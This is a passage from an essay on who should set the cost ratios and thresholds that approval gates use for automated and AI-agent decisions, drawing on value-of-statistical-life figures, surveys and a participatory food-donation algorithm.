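With either set of weights, a payment with a 10% risk of fraud goes through if the customer is poor but not if the customer is rich. The argument for this is that $10 matters more to someone who is short of money, and the constants are supposed to measure how bad a loss is. Courts already reason this way about punishment. Bambauer and Roth note that courts let plaintiffs bring up a defendant's wealth, since a large award may have little effect on a very rich defendant.

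Economists' standard objection is that taxes and benefits are a better way to help poor people than adjusting every price and rule. A gate that gives more weight to poorer customers' losses accepts more fraud to spare them trouble, and they might prefer to receive the money lost to that fraud. The reply is that nobody will send them that money, and the tax system does not compensate a customer whose card is declined at the pharmacy.

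Weights for individual customers also have practical problems. The firm would need to know or guess each person's income, which is intrusive, and fraudsters would learn to look poor. Richer customers could fairly complain that the firm trusts them less on the same evidence. The fraud losses also might not fall on people with average incomes. If a discount shop raises prices to cover them, its poorer customers pay for the extra fraud, and much of the case for a looser threshold disappears.

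A firm can avoid most of this by using one weight for everybody the gate affects. A lender whose applicants have half the average income could double the money value of their losses in $C_{FR}$ and apply the same threshold to all of them. The US Department of Transportation similarly uses a single value of a statistical life, although richer people would pay more for a safer road. Preventing a death on a road through a poor district therefore counts as much as preventing one on a road through a rich district.

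## Who should have the authority to set the constants

Authority is the right to choose the constants. A lender that doubles the weight of its applicants' losses gives them plenty of standing but no authority, because they didn't choose the doubling. Some of them might have asked for triple the weight, or for no extra weight and a lower interest rate.

Suppose a water utility uses an AI agent to adjust pumps and valves, and an approval gate checks each change. If the gate blocks a harmless change, an engineer has to drive out and make it by hand, which costs $500. If the gate approves a harmful change, badly treated water reaches people's homes and, in one case out of 100, kills someone. Assume the other losses are small enough to ignore. One manager counts a death as a loss of $5 million, so $C_{FA}$ is $50,000, $R$ is 100 and the threshold is 1.0%. Another manager counts a death as $20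 million, which makes $R$ 400 and the threshold 0.25%. Although both managers have counted every resident, the first would approve a change with a 0.5% risk and the second would block it. A resident could fairly ask why either of them gets to decide.

### The company that builds or runs the gate

The utility knows which valves have a backup, how long a wrong setting takes to reach a house and how often the agent makes mistakes. An outsider might need months to learn this. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide for organisations that automate their decisions, states that an organisation and its leadership have the best specific knowledge to judge which risks matter most in their context. The utility also has to answer for the result, and if someone else set the constants, it could blame that person when the water made people ill.

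Even if the company has the authority to set the constants, a single engineer may end up choosing them. Without automation, as Caetano and colleagues describe it, a board sets the strategy, managers turn it into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules with some discretion. Automation replaces the front-line staff with developers and their software. Managers then have to state their objectives far more precisely than they are used to, and the developers who receive the instructions may not know the business. A board that asks for "safety first" could end up with an $R$ of 50 that a developer picked to meet a deadline.

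The main objection is conflict of interest. The utility pays for every call-out but may pay only part of the loss when someone dies, so its private ratio is too low. Caetano and colleagues warn that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk wherever they have discretion, and the risk and compliance practitioners they spoke to described this as a real problem. The public seems to suspect this too. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

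AI developers have done little consultation that could allay that suspicion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one framework, evidently OpenAI's, at 0% for its process for defining tolerable risk. The reviewers found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what level of risk they would accept. They also found no justification for departing from the levels of risk that other industries tolerate.

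A defender of company control can point out that if the utility had to pay the full loss from every death, it would have no reason to understate that loss. But the courts would then decide the amount, and the utility would only enter their figure into its gate. Liability therefore supports leaving the factual estimates to the company, such as the one-in-100 chance of a death and the $500 call-out, but it doesn't show that the company should choose the dollar value of a resident's life.

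### The user or customer

A programmer who backs everything up might think that a bad deletion is five times as bad as a needless interruption. A researcher with the only copy of ten years of work might think it is 500 times as bad. If each of them bears all the losses, nobody else needs to agree with either number. The programmer can have a 17% threshold and the researcher can have 0.2%, and a vendor that imposed one setting on both would serve at least one of them badly.

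Consent can make a risk permissible, as well as showing what people prefer. People may take risks with their own property that it would be wrong for others to impose on them, even if the others correctly guessed the ratio of losses they would choose. Consent also avoids some of the difficulty of comparing losses that have no common unit, since people can trade their own time against their own files without having to justify the exchange rate.

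But outsiders haven't consented. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, give the example of a legal dispute in which one side decides to use an AI adviser and the other has to deal with the consequences. Likewise, the water utility's managers can accept the vendor's terms when they buy the agent, but the residents who drink the water probably can't switch to another supplier.

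The best reply limits each user's authority to the user's own losses. In the earlier shared-cluster example, deleting the wrong job caused a loss of 4 to the user and 36 to the job's owner, and an unnecessary block caused a loss of 1. Suppose the user may change the 4 but not the 36. A user who doesn't mind the embarrassment can lower the 4 to 0, which gives an $R$ of 36 and a threshold of 2.7%. A very anxious user can raise it to 20, which gives an $R$ of 56 and a threshold of 1.8%. The user can still influence the threshold, but can't raise it anywhere near the 20% that would apply if the owner's loss didn't count.

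This only works if the gate can correctly identify whose job it is, and the agent got that wrong in the real incident. It also doesn't specify who sets the 36. The owner would be an obvious choice, but may not know about the agent until the job is gone.

Users may not have meaningfully consented to a ratio even when the losses are their own. Someone who has never opened the settings page hasn't really chosen one, and a user who approves 97% of prompts may not be choosing much either.

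### A public body with one figure for everyone

American agencies already set a common price for one very serious loss through the value of a statistical life, which Viscusi used as a yardstick for court awards. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) mentions job choices and consumer purchases as decisions in which safety already plays a part.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, removing a one-in-10,000 risk of death is worth $1,420 to each person who faces it. The figure isn't what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

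The department doesn't repeat the underlying research every year. It starts from a value of $9.1 million for 2012 and adjusts it for inflation and for changes in real income, meaning income after inflation. If the value grows in proportion to income, the adjustment from one year to the next is

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} \times (1 + \text{inflation}) \times (1 + \text{real income growth})$$

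With 3% inflation and 1% real income growth, $14.2 million would become about $14.8 million. Since 2012, the two adjustments have raised the figure by 56%.

Other agencies have used different numbers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses roughly $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that doubled the value for people under 18, to $26 million, in supplementary calculations that test how much a result depends on its assumptions. The table applies each value to the water utility's gate.

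| Value of preventing one death | $C_{FA}$ | $R$ | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11.7 million (EPA) | $117,000 | 234 | 0.43% |
| $14.2 million (Department of Transportation) | $142,000 | 284 | 0.35% |
| $26 million (Consumer Product Safety Commission, under 18) | $260,000 | 520 | 0.19% |

The EPA's and the Department of Transportation's values lead to similar thresholds, while the utility's two managers disagreed by a factor of four. A public agency's figure also exists before any particular decision, so a company can't adjust it to get a change approved. Residents who dislike the figure know whom to complain to.

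Critics object that a single number doesn't account for context. Workers usually get paid extra for taking a dangerous job, but residents get nothing for drinking water that might be unsafe, so a value based on workers' choices may be too low for residents. Many people would also pay more to protect a child than an adult. The commission doubled the value to try to reflect this.

The commission withdrew the guidance after less than two years and went back to one value for all ages (Federal Register, 2026). It now considered the evidence too weak, because the doubling relied on four surveys, some of parents in places such as Milan and Orlando, and none about consumer products. Under the guidance, the value of protecting someone would also have halved on their 18th birthday. The commission worried that a higher value for children could lead to a lower one for old people, and recalled the outcry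 in 2003 when the EPA applied a "senior discount" to deaths of people over 65.

The commission replies to the context objection that an agency can openly adopt a policy of giving children priority without changing the price of a life. For the water gate, a regulator could require a stricter threshold for pipes that serve schools and explain why. Anyone could then argue about that rule, which is harder when the same preference is built into a multiplier.

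Part of the dispute was about authority within the government. In 2024 the commission said that, as an independent agency, it didn't have to follow the White House budget office's guidelines on valuing lives. By 2026 it had concluded that it did, because the Constitution gives executive power to the President. So people who agree that a public body should set the constants may still disagree about which one.

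A public body can also stop using its number. In January, ABC News (2026) reported that the EPA would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules for ozone and fine particles, two common air pollutants. The agency thought the estimates were too uncertain. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, wrote that it would still consider lives saved when setting pollution limits. Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method for pricing health risks, told Newsday that using a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* rebuts the agency's reasons point by point, noting among other things that regulatory analyses have always involved uncertainty.

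If an approval gate left the deaths out of the sum, the only remaining loss would be the $500 call-out, so $R$ would be 0 and the gate would approve every change unless someone weighed the deaths separately. An agency that doubts an estimate could use a range instead of leaving it out. Still, the EPA made its change in public, and economists and journalists could attack it within days. When an engineer changes a company's cutoff, the people affected may never find out.

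### The people who bear the errors

The remaining candidates are the people whose water, loan or liberty is at stake. They know better than a manager what the loss would be like, and they have more reason to accept a rule they helped to make than one that someone else imposed. At present they seldom get to help make these rules. Kieslich and colleagues point out that companies do most of the risk assessment themselves and rely heavily on experts, and that neither European nor German law requires them to ask the public.

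People can weigh the risks and benefits of AI, at least in outline, when researchers ask them to. Kieslich and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 488 Germans about two uses of AI: a chatbot that gives legal advice, and a tool that proposes settlements in legal conflicts. The respondents identified many different risks and benefits and reasoned in complex ways about the trade-offs between them. This shows that the public can contribute something relevant, but the survey doesn't produce a cost ratio that developers could use.

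In *False positives vs. false negatives*, discussed earlier with the Philadelphia homicide forecasts, Kang and Wu asked 575 Americans to choose a cost ratio for a criminal-justice decision. Each person read a short description in which the seriousness of the offence and the stage of the process varied at random. On the whole, respondents accepted more false alarms than misses, but fewer false alarms than existing risk tools assume. The seriousness of the offence affected how many false alarms they would accept.

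If the same is true of Philadelphia, the public would choose a ratio below the officials' 10. The department's setting would then be even harder to defend, since it did better than flagging nobody only at ratios above 14.9. The comparison isn't exact, because a false alarm in Philadelphia meant extra services, and people might accept more false alarms of that kind than wrongful detentions.

#### Unstable answers and weak numeracy

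Surveys differ on which errors people would rather accept. Bystranowski and Hannikainen (2023) ran three experiments with 2,492 participants about laws that ban one kind of conduct because it often accompanies a crime. Support for these laws depended mainly on how many innocent people they would catch, and much less on how many guilty people they would miss. Kang and Wu's respondents, by contrast, accepted more false alarms than misses. Both results may be sound, since convicting an innocent person is worse than many of the consequences of using a risk tool. But using either survey to set a gate would give a good deal of authority to the person who wrote the questions.

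In six experiments with 3,484 American adults, people were more willing to tolerate mistaken punishments before any had happened than afterwards. A panel that approves a ratio in January might therefore reject it in June, after meeting someone the gate wrongly refused. It's not obvious which decision should count.

Kang and Wu found that numeracy influenced which ratio people chose. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) cites a study in which 73% of Americans preferred a free full-body CT scan to $1,000, although such scans aren't recommended for healthy people. Someone who values detection that highly, without considering false alarms, would probably set a gate too strictly. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds that preferences are especially likely to be unstable when people have no experience to learn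 from, as with most disasters.

Noetel surveyed 933 Australians about disasters of this kind. 94% expected AI in general to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If every year of delay is equally bad, those people regard a catastrophe as worse than about 220 years of delay (10/0.045).

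Half of the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the other half would, at least 44% of the sample both demanded aviation-grade safety and would take a 1% chance of catastrophe. These answers don't necessarily contradict each other, since a risk per flight isn't directly comparable with the risk of a single global catastrophe. The more likely explanation is that the aviation question doesn't mention giving anything up for safety, whereas the climate question includes a large reward for taking a risk. A cost ratio weighs one side of a trade-off against the other, so only questions that include both sides can help to set one.

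#### A participatory algorithm for donated food

Designers can deal with some of these problems by working with fewer people for longer. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) did this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to other charities. Its staff decided by hand where to send each donation, often according to convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to help. Sending food where people needed it most would be fairer but could mean longer drives for the volunteers.

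Over a year, 23 people took part, including the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and employees of the recipient organisations. They compared pairs of possible deliveries, and software learned each person's priorities from the answers. They could also write explicit rules, for instance by assigning points to a neighbourhood's poverty rate and to the driving distance. Each participant then looked at example decisions by the learned version and the written version, and chose the version that represented them better.

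When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the possible destinations, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With three options, first place in a ranking earns 2 points, second earns 1 and third earns 0, and the option with the most points comes first. Staff see the combined ranking with an explanation and make the final decision.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations. It distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants trusted the result and thought it was fair. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in the managers' own decisions, which suggests that instability isn't a reason to prefer managers to the public.

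Representation was weaker. Almost all the participants were white volunteers from the charity's contact list, and only 15 completed every individual session. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for the people who eat the food, because the charity had no contact details for those people and the researchers thought that they would know too little about how deliveries worked. The staff may well know what their clients need, but the third parties affected by a gate often have nobody like this to speak for them.

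The number of seats each group gets can determine the result. Suppose a payments firm uses the Borda rule to choose among three fraud cutoffs. Fraud staff rank them strict, middle, loose, and customers rank them in the opposite order.

| Panel | Points for strict | Points for middle | Points for loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fraud staff, 2 customers | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 fraud staff, 3 customers | 4 | 5 | 6 |

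Replacing one member reverses the outcome even though nobody has changed their mind, so whoever allocates the seats holds much of the authority. Choosing residents or customers by lottery would be fairer than asking for volunteers, though those chosen can still decline.

A year of sessions is also more than most people would give to every gate that affects them. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" when repeated consultations lead to nothing. Panels make most sense for a few important constants that many gates can share.

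### Where the four answers part

Separating the factual estimates from the weights removes some of the disagreement. The utility's engineers are the best people to estimate how often a harmful change will kill someone (here, one time in 100), but their training doesn't cover how bad a death is compared with a call-out. Anyone who wants experts to set the ratio has to explain what the experts know about that comparison. An economist could answer that experts know how people trade money against risk in their own lives, which is the idea behind the $14.2 million figure.

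The disagreement about consent is deeper, because supporters of user choice think an individual's agreement is what makes a risk acceptable. But all the town's residents drink the same water, so the gate can't apply one threshold to a cautious household and another to its neighbour. If 60% of residents vote for a looser gate, the other 40% bear a risk they voted against. A panel or a vote can make the choice more legitimate, but neither provides the individual consent that the programmer with backups gave by choosing a loose setting.

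People also disagree about how to hold the decision-maker accountable. Customers can leave a company if they have an alternative, courts can make it pay, and voters can remove a government. A panel of volunteers faces none of these checks. More than 270 experts contributed to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, but gave the main responsibility to developers and to governance bodies such as regulators. The study warns of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share responsibility and none really holds it. Dividing authority over an approval gate carries this danger unless each number has one named owner.

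Who sets the constants matters more when the loss can't be undone. If a shop's gate refuses too many honest customers, the shop can apologise, compensate them and change the ratio next month, so it seems reasonable to let the shop choose first and hear complaints later. If a utility's water kills someone, changing the ratio afterwards doesn't help that person, so the case is much stronger for settling the ratio beforehand and involving someone other than the utility in the decision.

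### A public floor with local choice above it

These differences suggest giving different people authority over different losses. *The Right to AI* mentions hybrid schemes that combine local autonomy with standard guidelines. Coding agents already have a private version of such a scheme, in which users can make exceptions to some of the vendor's rules but not to its hard denies. A public version might look like this.

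| Loss | Who sets its weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own time or files | The user | The user consents to the risk and bears it |
| A colleague's work | Their employer | It can restore the work or pay someone to redo it |
| A stranger's loss that money can repair | The company, within a public range | The stranger can claim compensation, but had no say |
| A stranger's death or other permanent loss | A public body sets a minimum, which the people at risk can raise | Nobody can put the error right |

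The public body would require the water utility to count a death as at least $14.2 million, which gives an $R$ of at least 284 and a threshold of at most 0.35%. The residents could then vote to be more careful. If they doubled the value, the threshold would fall to 0.18%. If the agent proposed 400 changes a year with risks between the two thresholds, averaging 0.25%, blocking them would add about $200,000 a year in call-outs, or $4 for each of 50,000 households. It would prevent an average of one harmful change a year, and so one death in a century. The residents, who are also the people at risk, would therefore pay $20 million per death prevented.

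The harder case is a poor town that wants to go below the floor. Its residents might prefer to count a death as $7.1 million, with a threshold of 0.70%, and spend the savings on something else. If they all agreed, it would be hard to justify the government stopping them. But they probably won't, and children and visitors drink the water without having a vote. That is a reason to have a floor, but to set it lower than the most cautious town would like.

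A minimum for $R$ protects people only from false approvals, so where outsiders are harmed by both kinds of error, they need a maximum as well. If the permitted range were 2 to 20, a lender could choose any threshold from 33% down to 4.8%, based on its own costs and its customers' views.

The floor also depends on honest estimates of risk. If the utility kept the $14.2 million but claimed that a harmful change kills someone only once in 10,000 cases, $R$ would fall from 284 to 2.8 and the threshold would rise to 26%. A regulator therefore needs the power to check the estimates as well as the price. Residents and independent engineers could help if the utility published the price and the estimates and let them file objections. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) proposes a similar process for a public atlas of participatory AI projects. The people described in a record can attach corrections and disputes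 to it, and each record shows how strong its evidence is.
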